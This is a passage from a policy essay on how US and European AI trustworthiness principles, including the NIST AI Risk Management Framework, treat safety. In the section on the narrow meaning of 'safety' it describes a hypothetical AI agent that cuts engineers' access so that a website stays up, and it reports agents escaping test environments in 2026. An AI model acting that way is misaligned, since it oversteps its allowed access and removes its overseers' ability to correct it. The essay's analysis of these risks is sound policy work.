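The fourth principle does not define safety, and its examples are mostly about attackers, as in the administration's other documents from 2019 and 2020. Two other principles do more to prevent accidents. The third requires agencies to use an AI system only in ways that fit what it was trained for. This would stop an agency from moving a cleaning robot from an office to a factory floor without further work. The seventh requires agencies to test their systems regularly and says they should be able to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any whose results don't fit their intended use. The OECD added a similar paragraph to its safety principle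 more than three years later. The seventh principle also covers a system that achieves its programmed goal but not what the agency wanted, because the test is intended use.

To find such systems, the order requires each agency to list its AI uses every year, compare them with the principles, and plan to fix or retire any that fall short. The first round could end as late as 540 days after the order. But an official of the same agency approves the plans, agencies only have to "strive" to carry them out within their existing resources, and nobody can sue to enforce the order. Agencies must publish the lists where practicable, so outsiders can learn which systems an agency uses, though not necessarily how they performed in tests.

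It also exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, research and development, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. Congress later told the White House budget office to consider the nine principles when writing AI guidance for agencies, according to the text of the provision on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. An instruction to "consider" the principles is weak, but it put them in statute.

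### The list that Congress wrote

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defence act. It required NIST to work with other public and private organisations to write a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. The framework had to identify ways to develop trustworthy systems, assess how trustworthy a system is and reduce the risks from AI systems.

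The risk framework also had to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. NIST quoted the statute's list in its 2022 report to Congress: "explainability, transparency, safety, privacy, security, robustness, fairness, bias, ethics, validation, verification, interpretability". The list is open-ended because the act adds other properties common to all sectors.

Congress thus reversed most of the choices NIST had made in August 2019. It restored transparency, privacy and robustness, which NIST had removed, and added fairness, which NIST had refused to include. The table compares NIST's 2019 plan with the three documents that followed it.

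| Attribute | NIST plan, 2019 | Executive Order 13960, 2020 | Initiative Act, 2020 | AI RMF, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explainability | Yes | As "understandable" | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resilience | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | No | Under validity |
| Objectivity | Yes | No | No | No |
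| Accountability | Text box only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transparency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | No | As a legal duty | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | No | No | Yes | Under validity |
| Fairness | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The statute lists different kinds of items. Safety is a property of a system, bias is a fault, and validation and verification are checks that people perform on a system. An engineer can't tell from the list how the items relate to one another, so NIST had to work that out.

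The act gives NIST a separate duty to support standards for testing bias in training data and applications, but no such duty for safety. It also allows agencies to fund testbeds where users can evaluate AI systems before deployment, which is part of what AI safety organisations had asked for in 2019, but it does not require a testbed specifically for safety.

Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, an online copy of that part of the US Code, defines AI as a machine-based system that acts on "a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD used the same phrase in 2019 and changed it in November 2023, but the American statute still includes "human-defined". NIST had dropped the word from its own definition by January 2023, ten months before the OECD did, so its framework applies more clearly to systems with learned goals than the law that ordered it does.

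### Seven characteristics on a common base

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on January 26, 2023, after a formal request for information, three large workshops, a concept paper and two drafts. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the section of the framework on attributes, lists seven "characteristics" of trustworthy AI:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
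- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes managing harmful bias

NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics, because NIST considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST reasons that systems create risks when they are inaccurate, unreliable or generalise poorly beyond their training data. Certifying a hospital's triage program as private and explainable would also mean little if the program often ranked patients wrongly.

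Validity and reliability are a weaker base for safety than for trustworthiness as a whole. A delivery robot that stops every few metres is unreliable but unlikely to hurt anybody. A system can also be valid and reliable but harmful if its requirements are wrong. For example, the video platform's recommendation system may meet its requirement to increase watch time month after month while making some teenagers ill.

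NIST does provide a way to catch this second problem, but not under the heading of safety. In the validity entry of the Playbook, a companion guide with suggested actions, NIST warns about proxies, meaning measurable quantities that developers use in place of something they can't measure directly, such as honesty or a person's likelihood of committing a crime. Developers should show "construct validity", meaning that a measure captures the concept they care about. For the video platform, this would mean showing that watch time reflects what viewers want or need. This is probably the closest the framework comes to a test for a misspecified objective, but an organisation could follow every suggestion under "safe" without reading the entry on validity.

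NIST drew "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside the other characteristics because it relates to all of them. A transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair, but outsiders struggle to tell whether an opaque one is.

### What "safe" means in the framework

The 2019 plan did not define safety. The framework uses the definition in ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 technical specification on trustworthiness. By that definition, an AI system is safe if it does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

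This is an engineer's definition, but unlike the IEC's it counts danger to property and the environment even when nobody could get hurt. It also refers to danger rather than injury, so a robot that rolls into traffic is unsafe even if every driver brakes in time.

The phrase "under defined conditions" limits NIST's definition of "safe". A company could define the conditions as dry pavements in daylight, and a robot that skids into people on ice would still meet the definition. The OECD's safety principle is broader because it includes foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. NIST partly addresses this limit under "valid and reliable", where robustness requires a system to minimise harm to people in unexpected settings.

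NIST advises that work on safety should draw on fields such as transport and healthcare. It suggests simulation, testing in the setting where the system will work, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from "intended or expected functionality". The ability to intervene is relevant to the accidents that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016 because it can be used even when there is no fault or attack, though somebody has to notice the departure first.

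### Trade-offs, and when to stop

The framework says little about trade-offs between safety and anything else. NIST gives three examples of conflicts between characteristics: interpretability against privacy, accuracy against interpretability, and privacy against accuracy when data are scarce. It says that measurement can reveal a trade-off but can't settle it, because the answer depends on values, and that an organisation should resolve the conflict in a way it can disclose and justify.

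NIST also describes two ways of combining the characteristics. It calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but it also tells organisations to balance the characteristics according to context. Suppose an assessor scores a system from 0 to 10 on each of the seven characteristics, and it gets 2 for safety and 10 for everything else. Its overall score is 2 if the lowest score decides, but almost 9 if the assessor averages them. The framework doesn't call for numerical scores, but an organisation deciding whether to launch a product will use one of these approaches or something between them, and only the first prevents strengths elsewhere from outweighing poor safety.

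In *AI RMF 1.0*, NIST wants organisations to deal first, and most thoroughly, with safety risks that could kill or seriously injure people. It gives no such instruction for the other six characteristics. Elsewhere in the document, it gives the same priority to whichever risks an organisation itself considers highest. So a bank may decide that its greatest risk is unfair lending, but a carmaker shouldn't rank a lethal defect below a privacy problem.

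The framework also advises organisations to stop development and deployment where severe harm is occurring or about to occur, or where "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage the risks. Including development is important because the 2019 plan had no standard for safe research. Under this advice, a laboratory that found a catastrophic risk in an experimental model should stop developing it.

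However, NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Laws and industry rules may set limits, and where none exist, the organisation should define a reasonable tolerance. The disputed sentence on "system owners" in the 2019 plan had the same main idea. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply where people can't settle how much risk to tolerate, and catastrophic risks from new kinds of AI seem a likely example.

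NIST's suggestion about which systems to give lower priority has held up poorly. It wrote that systems may deserve lower priority at first if they interact only with other computers and their training data are not sensitive. A coding agent in a closed test environment meets the first condition, and in 2026 agents from several companies got out of such environments. NIST also wrote that organisations should keep reassessing these systems, since they can affect safety indirectly.

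### One safety item and a delivery robot

The framework's practical part has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers context and possible harms, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers decisions and responses. Each function contains numbered outcomes. The main one for safety is MEASURE 2.6 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). Under this item, an organisation regularly evaluates a system for safety risks. Before deployment, it also demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, especially outside the limits of its knowledge.

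Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots on a city's pavements.

**Govern.** The company decides how much risk management the robots need (GOVERN 1.3) and makes its executives responsible for decisions about risk (GOVERN 2.3). It also needs practices that encourage a "safety-first mindset" (GOVERN 4.1). The evidence would be a written policy, training records and the name of the responsible executive. An auditor could check that these exist, but could not easily check whether the staff have the mindset.

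In the **Map** function, the company describes where and how the robots will operate (MAP 1.1), records its risk tolerance (MAP 1.5), and estimates the likelihood and size of each possible effect (MAP 5.1). The hazards might include tripping pedestrians, blocking wheelchair ramps and rolling into the road. The company might decide to tolerate at most one fall needing medical treatment per 100,000 deliveries. It doesn't need outside approval for that figure unless the city requires it.

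**Measure.** The company can now carry out MEASURE 2.6. NIST's Playbook suggests starting with simulations and then stress-testing the robots, for example under heavy loads and in conditions like those of past accidents or near misses. The company should document the range of conditions in which a robot failed safely, perhaps by stopping at the kerb when its camera cut out. It should also rehearse its response to incidents and collect statistics on injuries, response times and time out of service.

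Demonstrating safety takes a lot of data. If the true rate were one fall per 20,000 deliveries, five times the company's limit, a trial of 20,000 deliveries would still have about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of no falls. In general, if the true rate is *p*, the probability of no falls in *n* deliveries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the company would need roughly 300,000 deliveries without a fall to conclude with 95% confidence that it was within its limit. For a fatal accident that it would tolerate once in ten million deliveries, it would need 30 million deliveries without one. Companies therefore have to rely on simulations for the worst harms, and assume that the simulations resemble real streets.

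Under the Manage function, the company decides whether to go ahead (MANAGE 1.1), formally weighing the risks against the benefits, as NIST recommends in the Playbook. It tells buyers and users about the remaining risks (MANAGE 1.4), keeps a working way to deactivate the robots (MANAGE 2.4), and reports incidents to the people affected (MANAGE 4.3). The evidence would include a signed decision, a statement of remaining risks, and post-launch records.

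By the end, the company would have a substantial file, and a city official or a court could learn much more from it than from a general promise of trustworthy AI. This improves on the 2019 plan, which named safety without linking it to any evidence.

But the framework does not require anybody outside the company to read the file. MEASURE 1.3 calls for internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers "and/or independent assessors", so employees from another team are enough. The Playbook notes that independent auditors may bring a useful perspective and suggests asking whether third parties could audit the system. It advises collecting safety statistics in case the company shares them with affected communities, or because an overseer requires them. NIST does not inspect systems or issue certificates under the framework. An outside check depends on a customer, an insurer, a regulator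 or a legislature, since some state laws refer to the framework.

A company can also use only part of the AI RMF. NIST states that the actions in the four functions are not a checklist, and that readers of the Playbook may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation should document any risk it can't or won't measure. That is more honest than inventing a number, but it means that two companies can both say they follow the AI RMF when only one of them has tested its system for a given risk.

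### A robot that makes people step aside

MEASURE 2.6 covers safety risks "as identified in the MAP function", so a hazard that nobody identified in that earlier step may go untested. The older safety standards have the same limit, because they protect people only from recognised hazards.

Suppose the robots earn reward for fast deliveries and learn that pedestrians step aside if a robot drives straight at them. Nobody falls, so the injury statistics look excellent, but some elderly residents stop walking to the shops. The reward encourages behavior the company didn't want.

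The company could catch this using other parts of the framework. NIST observes that early decisions about a system's purposes and objectives can change how it behaves. MEASURE 3.1 covers ways to track unanticipated risks, and MEASURE 3.3 covers ways for communities to report problems. Under MANAGE 1.1, the company determines whether the system achieves its "intended purposes and stated objectives". The robots achieve the stated objective of speed but perhaps not the intended purpose, which was presumably to deliver food without forcing people off the pavement. A careful reader could use the difference between the two phrases to test for misspecification. But NIST doesn't develop this test or suggest how to carry it out when the company hasn't written down the intended purpose.

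The framework therefore deals with misspecified objectives in several places without calling them a safety problem. It does more about them than the OECD or the 2019 plan did, but it depends on residents complaining and on staff being willing to treat the complaints as evidence about the objective, not just as a public relations problem.

### Risks that generative AI added

On July 26, 2024, NIST published a generative AI profile of the framework, covering systems that produce text, images and other content. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or sector. NIST's main web page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the profile as a way to identify the risks unique to generative AI and choose actions to address them.

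The profile is organised around twelve risks. They include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; confabulation, in which a model confidently states falsehoods; violent or hateful content; threats to the integrity of public information; intellectual property infringement; and unhealthy relationships with AI systems, such as over-reliance and emotional attachment.

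Some of these risks fit the 2019 attributes. Confabulation is a failure of accuracy, and attacks on a model are a security problem. But the risk from weapons doesn't fit, because a model that gives a terrorist correct instructions for making a pathogen is accurate and reliable, and its ability to explain each step makes it more dangerous. The 2019 list described qualities that a good product should have, and a dangerous model can score well on most of them.

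The characteristic "safe" could cover this case, since the result endangers human life. But a developer might argue that helping a terrorist lies outside the "defined conditions" of use. By naming the risk, NIST made that argument harder and gave evaluators something specific to test. The twelve risks do not include misspecified objectives.

### How a new government edits the list

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, covered the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, listing safety alongside trustworthiness. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The words "safe" and "trustworthy" appear in it only in the title of Biden's order. In the new order, Trump called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social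 agendas" and told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and write an action plan.

The AI RMF survived because an act of Congress required it. The generative AI profile was more vulnerable because NIST had produced it under Biden's order, but NIST still listed it on the framework's page in 2026.

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. According to a notice at the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the plan directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

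These instructions affect the framework unevenly. GOVERN 3 covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context. But the sections on the seven characteristics and the four functions don't mention misinformation or climate change by name, although MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact. The instruction on misinformation matters more for the generative AI profile, which lists information integrity among its twelve risks.

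The revision could affect safety even though the instruction does not target it. NIST recommended diverse teams partly because people with different backgrounds are more likely to notice unexpected hazards. A wheelchair user, for example, would probably think of blocked ramps sooner than most engineers. NIST can remove the references to demographic diversity and still ask for diverse expertise, so any loss of safety could be small.

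What will happen to fairness is less certain. NIST's description of fairness mentions "equality and equity", which may be one of the references NIST has to remove. But Congress required definitions of fairness, bias and safety, so NIST can't drop these subjects unless Congress changes the law. A president can order NIST to rewrite what it says about any attribute in the statute, and NIST could make the definition short or vague.

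On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which explicitly builds on Executive Order 13960. It adds two principles for the large language models that agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking overlaps with the 2020 order's principle of accuracy. Ideological neutrality is new as a named attribute, though it has something in common with the "objectivity" that NIST listed in 2019.

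The order makes the two principles part of federal contracts, and a supplier that breaks them may have to pay for taking its model out of service. In 2019 NIST declined to add "safe and trustworthy" to a passage about government purchasing. Six years later the White House used purchasing to enforce neutrality rather than safety or trustworthiness.

### The unfinished revision and the newest guidance

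In August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, NIST said it was still revising the framework and intended to update the Playbook only afterwards. Organisations therefore kept using the 2023 text, including the passages the White House wanted removed. NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028 in any case.

NIST has meanwhile continued to extend the old text, and it still uses the word "trustworthy" after the change of government. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure", which will recommend risk management practices to operators of essential services. An executive order of September 29, 2026, directed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI) but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's web page on the whole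 field, was last modified the day after the order. Its title uses the new term, but the page lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

Most of NIST's other recent work is about security, incidents or evaluation, and less of it is organised around a list of attributes. In January 2026, NIST held a workshop on a draft profile for cybersecurity and AI. In July, it introduced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). On November 9, it released a draft that classifies attacks on AI agents and the defences against them, which is open for comment until December 18 (NIST, 2026).

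The guidance on incidents is closer to AI safety in the research sense. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator. The definition does not require an attacker, and it covers training as well as finished products. NIST's contribution came from the centre that began as the AI Safety Institute.

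In November NIST followed this with a report on a May workshop attended by more than 400 people. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harms due to misuse, malfunction or "unintended actions". NIST did this work because of the same Action Plan that ordered the cuts to the framework. The administration thus removed some social subjects from NIST's agenda while asking for more attention to systems that behave in ways nobody intended.

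The newest draft, from November 24, is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much access to a model improves people's performance at a task. For a dangerous task, such as making a weapon, an evaluator might give one group of volunteers a model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far they get on harmless parts of the work. A more reliable model would probably get a worse result on such a test, because its better help would produce more uplift. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027.

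## Whether the list weakened safety

Every major version of the list since July 2019 includes safety, but safety could still have lost something by becoming one attribute among several. Critics argue that organisations can now trade safety for other attributes, that the word covers less than it should, that talk of trust is mainly a way to sell AI, and that research and money went elsewhere. Others make the opposite complaint, that a narrow idea of AI safety has pushed aside fairness and the harms people already suffer.

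### Trading safety for other attributes

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a triage program and scores it from 0 to 1 on five attributes. The program gets 0.2 for safety and 0.9 each for security, privacy, reliability and explainability. Its average is (0.2 + 4 × 0.9) / 5 = 0.76. The program passes if the hospital requires an average of at least 0.7, but fails if the hospital requires at least 0.7 on each attribute.

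Averaging protects safety less as the list grows. If a program needs an average of 0.7 to pass and scores 0.9 on every attribute except safety, it passes with a safety score of at least 0.9 − 0.2*n*, where *n* is the number of attributes, including safety. The minimum safety score is 0.5 on a list of two attributes and 0.1 on a list of four. On a list of five, a program with a safety score of zero still passes, with an average of 0.72. A committee that adds privacy and explainability for good reasons can therefore unintentionally make safety matter less.

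The hospital could give safety extra weight. This program would fail if safety made up more than 2/7 of the total weight (about 29%) instead of 20%. But a program with the same safety score and perfect scores on everything else would pass unless safety's weight exceeded 37.5%. Only a minimum safety score reliably prevents high scores elsewhere from offsetting a low one for safety.

NIST does not tell organisations to average, and its risk framework leaves trade-offs to their judgement. Most organisations probably never calculate an average. The arithmetic is a simple model of a more ordinary conversation, in which a manager admits that the program has safety problems but says that the privacy lawyers are happy and the doctors like the explanations.

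The European Commission's expert group considered absolute limits on AI and dropped them. Klöver and Fanta describe how this happened in *No red lines*, a report based on interviews with members. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever the benefits. Their proposals included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and automated identification of people by their faces. Members from industry then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". The final text refers to "tensions" between principles, which people should weigh and document. Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, slides for the European Parliament, objected that some situations allow no ethically acceptable trade-off.

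The proposed red lines were mostly about what governments and armies might do with AI, so this episode is poor evidence that the group traded away safety in particular. It does show that a group writing a list may find it hard to agree on absolute rules. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a review of 84 sets of AI principles from various groups, also found it unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them.

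The best reply is that trade-offs exist with or without a list. A company whose only stated goal was safety would still weigh it against price and speed, and the engineers' definition of safety has always allowed some tolerable risk. A list at least makes the choice harder to hide, and it can also rule out some trade-offs. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) points out that, under the European guidelines, work on a system should not continue in the same form when no trade-off is ethically acceptable. NIST's framework similarly advises organisations to stop when they face catastrophic risks.

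However, the European veto protects "absolute" rights such as human dignity. For technical robustness, developers should minimise unintended harm and prevent "unacceptable" harm under the guidelines, which leaves room for judgement. The objection therefore applies strongly to any scheme that turns the list into a single grade or label, but only weakly to a list with a separate minimum for safety. None of the three 2019 documents specified how to combine the attributes, so they neither caused nor prevented this problem.

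### A narrower meaning of "safety"

Another complaint is that safety stayed on the list but came to mean little more than product safety. NIST's definition requires that a system not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". This works well for a product such as a delivery robot.

It works less well for an AI agent told to keep a company's website online. Suppose the agent learns that most outages happen when engineers do maintenance, and cancels their access. The website now stays up almost all the time. Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, so an assessor might have nothing to record under "safe". But the company gave the agent the wrong objective, and its staff can no longer correct the system. AI safety researchers would consider both problems central.

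There is direct evidence that the group drafting the European guidelines removed a section on long-term risks, which Metzinger and others had written. These risks included the danger that AI systems could become intelligent enough to act independently. Metzinger thought such scenarios very unlikely but didn't want the group to ignore them. The mathematician Olle Häggström recalls in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he worked with Metzinger on text that the group did not use.

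According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, rather than industry members, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed: the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Only a footnote survived, in which some members regard superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic". The section therefore disappeared because experts disagreed about which risks were realistic, and that disagreement would have made a document about "safe AI" just as hard to agree on.

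Part of the majority's view has become harder to defend because agents from several companies escaped their test environments in 2026. Whether machines could be conscious is still disputed.

Defenders of the list can also answer that the narrow meaning of "safety" is older than the list. Engineers used it long before 2019, and in 2016 federal planners had already left value alignment to researchers. Standards committees would probably have used much the same definition without the term "trustworthy AI", because they knew how to test for it.

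The wider concerns also appear elsewhere. The OECD's 2024 text calls for ways to override systems that show undesired behaviour. Under NIST's framework, an assessor could object that the website agent does not serve its intended purpose and that nobody can deactivate it. The objection to the narrow definition is therefore right about the word "safe" but overstated as a criticism of the documents as a whole. In practice, though, a company may give its safety staff only the items labelled "safe", leaving nobody specifically responsible for checking whether a system has the wrong objective.

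### Trust and the sale of AI

Other critics object to the word "trustworthy" itself. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) had already argued in *AI & Global Governance* that nobody should trust AI. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without being certain what the other will do. She argues that software isn't a peer and, more importantly, that people shouldn't need to trust it, because engineers can build a system so that others know how likely it is to do its assigned task and nothing else.

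Bryson argues that AI's complexity does not excuse companies from accountability. Bank employees' brains are far harder to inspect than any program, yet auditors can hold banks to account because banks keep records of who did what and why. She wants software companies to keep similar records, test their products before release, monitor them afterwards, and accept liability for damage unless they can prove they took proper care.

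The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three accounts of trust:

| Account | What it takes to trust somebody | Can AI meet it, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Predicting that they will do what you count on them to do | Yes, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | Believing that they act out of goodwill towards you | No, because AI has no feelings |
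| Normative | Expecting them to do what they ought to do, and to answer for it | No, because AI can't be morally responsible |

One of Ryan's examples is a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His female staff can rely on him as long as the law is enforced, but they would be wrong to trust him. If he stopped behaving well, they might be disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they never trusted him. Ryan thinks our relationship with AI is like this, so a hospital let down by a triage program might be disappointed but would not have been betrayed.

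Ryan worries that calling a program "trustworthy" could shift responsibility from people to the program. If such a program ranks a dying patient last, the hospital may describe the death as the program's mistake, when the useful questions are who tested the program and who decided to buy it. That would weaken safety, since people take more care when they expect to answer for the results.

Metzinger made the same conceptual objection and added a political one. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints excerpts from an April 2019 article in which he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy. He also noted that good, robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. A list of only the system's attributes would not reveal such use. In his view, the real purpose of the story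 about trustworthy AI was to develop future markets, and the ethics debate was decoration for an investment strategy.

The membership of the European group gives this some support. According to Klöver and Fanta, 23 of its 52 experts came from companies, or 26 including those from lobbying associations. Only four were experts in ethics. But membership alone doesn't prove a motive, and much of the inside account comes from Metzinger and from Ursula Pachl of a European consumer organisation, who were both unhappy with the result. The head of the lobbying association that Pachl blamed declined to comment.

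The motive is easier to establish, because policymakers stated it openly in official documents. Laux and colleagues quote the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which calls trustworthiness a "prerequisite" for the uptake of AI. According to *Beyond Trustworthy AI*, the first article of the EU's AI Act, as adopted, still includes the aim to "promote the uptake" of trustworthy AI. The American order of 2019 and the OECD Principles also connected trust with adoption.

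More specifically, Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned uses of AI with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of permitted high-risk systems to be acceptable, so a system with acceptable risks in effect counted as trustworthy. They object that developers, who want to sell the system, would make most of these judgements. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors, but none for the people the system makes decisions about.

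They also think a developer can't establish trustworthiness once and for all before a sale, because it depends on continued monitoring, communication and accountability, both for the system and for the institution that uses it. One of their examples of a widely criticised public AI project is a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods. Even if experts had judged its error rate acceptable, residents could have had good reasons to distrust it.

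One reply is that critics of the word take it too literally. In computing, "trustworthy" had meant since the 1990s that a system does what people expect despite faults and attacks, which is close to what Ryan calls reliance. The European group also applied the word to the people and processes around a system, and Ryan accepts that people can trust those. Bryson and the policy drafters disagree much more about the name than about what developers should do. Most of what she proposes, such as logging, testing and monitoring, appears in the policy documents under accountability or risk management.

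*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* extends this reply by describing trustworthy AI as a system of governance in which certificates and human oversight back the technology. On this view, a patient who relies on a certified triage program is really trusting its maker, certifier and regulator, who can all answer for their mistakes. The strength of this defence depends on how reliable the certificates are.

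Metzinger later sounded more sympathetic. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine for academics, he called the basic European idea exactly right. He said Europe had already lost to the United States and China in some areas of technology, and that ethically trustworthy products could help it compete again. He now accepted a commercial purpose like the one he had criticised two years earlier, provided the ethics was genuine.

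Engineers already define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. If the Commission defined trustworthiness in the same way, then the general term took its meaning from safety, which is the opposite of what critics of the list fear. This definition leaves open who decides which risks are acceptable, but that question is just as difficult for a standard on machine tools.

The concern about the adoption motive is harder to dismiss, because officials who want people to adopt AI have little reason to look for harm that users don't notice. Laux and colleagues report that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk are strongly correlated, but that researchers don't know which one causes the other. If people trust a technology because its risks turn out to be acceptable, governments that want adoption need to make it safe. But the regulator's good reputation might be enough to secure adoption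 if people accept the risks because they trust the regulator, at least until something goes wrong.

### Where research attention went

The last complaint is that fairness, transparency and explainability drew attention away from safety. Surveys of AI principles seem to support it. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents, fairness in 68, and "non-maleficence", which includes safety and security, in 60. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 documents and found fairness and non-discrimination in all of them, and safety and security in 81%.

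Even these figures may overstate how prominent safety was. Jobin and colleagues counted words such as "harm", "protection" and "precaution" as references to non-maleficence, and in the documents harm mostly meant discrimination, loss of privacy or bodily injury. A guideline could therefore count towards the 60 without mentioning accidents.

But the surveys can't show that "trustworthy AI" caused this. Jobin and colleagues posted their paper in June 2019, before NIST published its list that August, and only 28 of the documents they surveyed included trust as a principle. Fairness and transparency were already popular, yet NIST's list included safety and not the words "fairness" or "transparency". The surveys also count mentions, and mentioning a principle takes almost no effort.

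In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) of CSET searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers published from 2010 to 2021 for 13 keywords from NIST's risk framework. They found at least one keyword in 322,209 papers, or 14% of the AI papers in their collection. They then used a map of about 166,000 research clusters, which are groups of papers linked by citations, to count how many clusters contained an AI paper with each keyword.

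The table compares their results with the survey of principles. The categories don't match exactly, because Jobin and colleagues grouped related words together.

| Attribute | Sets of principles, out of 84 | Research clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 1,867 |
| Fairness | 68 | 958 |
| Safety | 60, including security and other terms | 9,120 |
| Accountability | 60, including responsibility | 608 |
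| Privacy | 47 | 2,620 |

Safety appears in more than nine times as many clusters as fairness, although more sets of principles include fairness. So an attribute's popularity in guidelines is a poor guide to how widely researchers use the word.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Much fairness research uses the word "bias", which appears in 7,334 clusters, but CSET's companion study of the keywords found that only about half of the papers using the word mean unfair discrimination. The others mean a technical part of an algorithm. The keyword "safety" also picks up papers on other subjects, including some that use AI to check whether cyclists are wearing helmets. A cluster is counted even if only one of its papers uses the keyword.

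Toney and Probasco then picked out the 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the keywords. These clusters contain almost 30,000 recent articles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 3*. Safety was the most common keyword in only one cluster, on the testing and verification of neural networks, while security was the most common in five. Toney and Probasco conclude that safety, like reliability, is more a widely used criterion than a separate field. The data also fit a less flattering explanation, that many researchers mention safety in an abstract but few specialise in it.

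The clusters on explainable AI, attacks on AI systems, and federated learning (a way to train a model without collecting everyone's data in one place) began to grow quickly around 2017, two years before the three policy documents. This is evidence against the idea that policy redirected research. Policymakers may have followed the researchers. However, the study's data end in 2021, so they would not show slower effects, and the study has no comparison with what would have happened if governments had used another term.

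In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a more recent review focused on safety research, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 papers and sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noisy data and outliers, and the second largest covered a lack of monitoring. The smallest covered "undesirable behaviour", which includes agents that modify themselves or resist correction.

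This is weak evidence that safety research itself avoided the problems that the policy lists leave out. The review's search terms were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and a search for "robust" naturally returns papers on noisy data. The review also left out most preprints and online forums, where much of the work on loss of control first appears. Its categories don't isolate the wrong-objective problem either. "System misspecification" includes slow retraining and the removal of private data from models, while research on agents whose goals differ from human preferences is mostly under "lack of control enforcement".

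Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers had grown since 2016. This is the best available reply to the complaint about attention, because safety research evidently didn't shrink after 2019, though it could have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. Their search ended on November 1, 2023, so it misses most of the research on current models.

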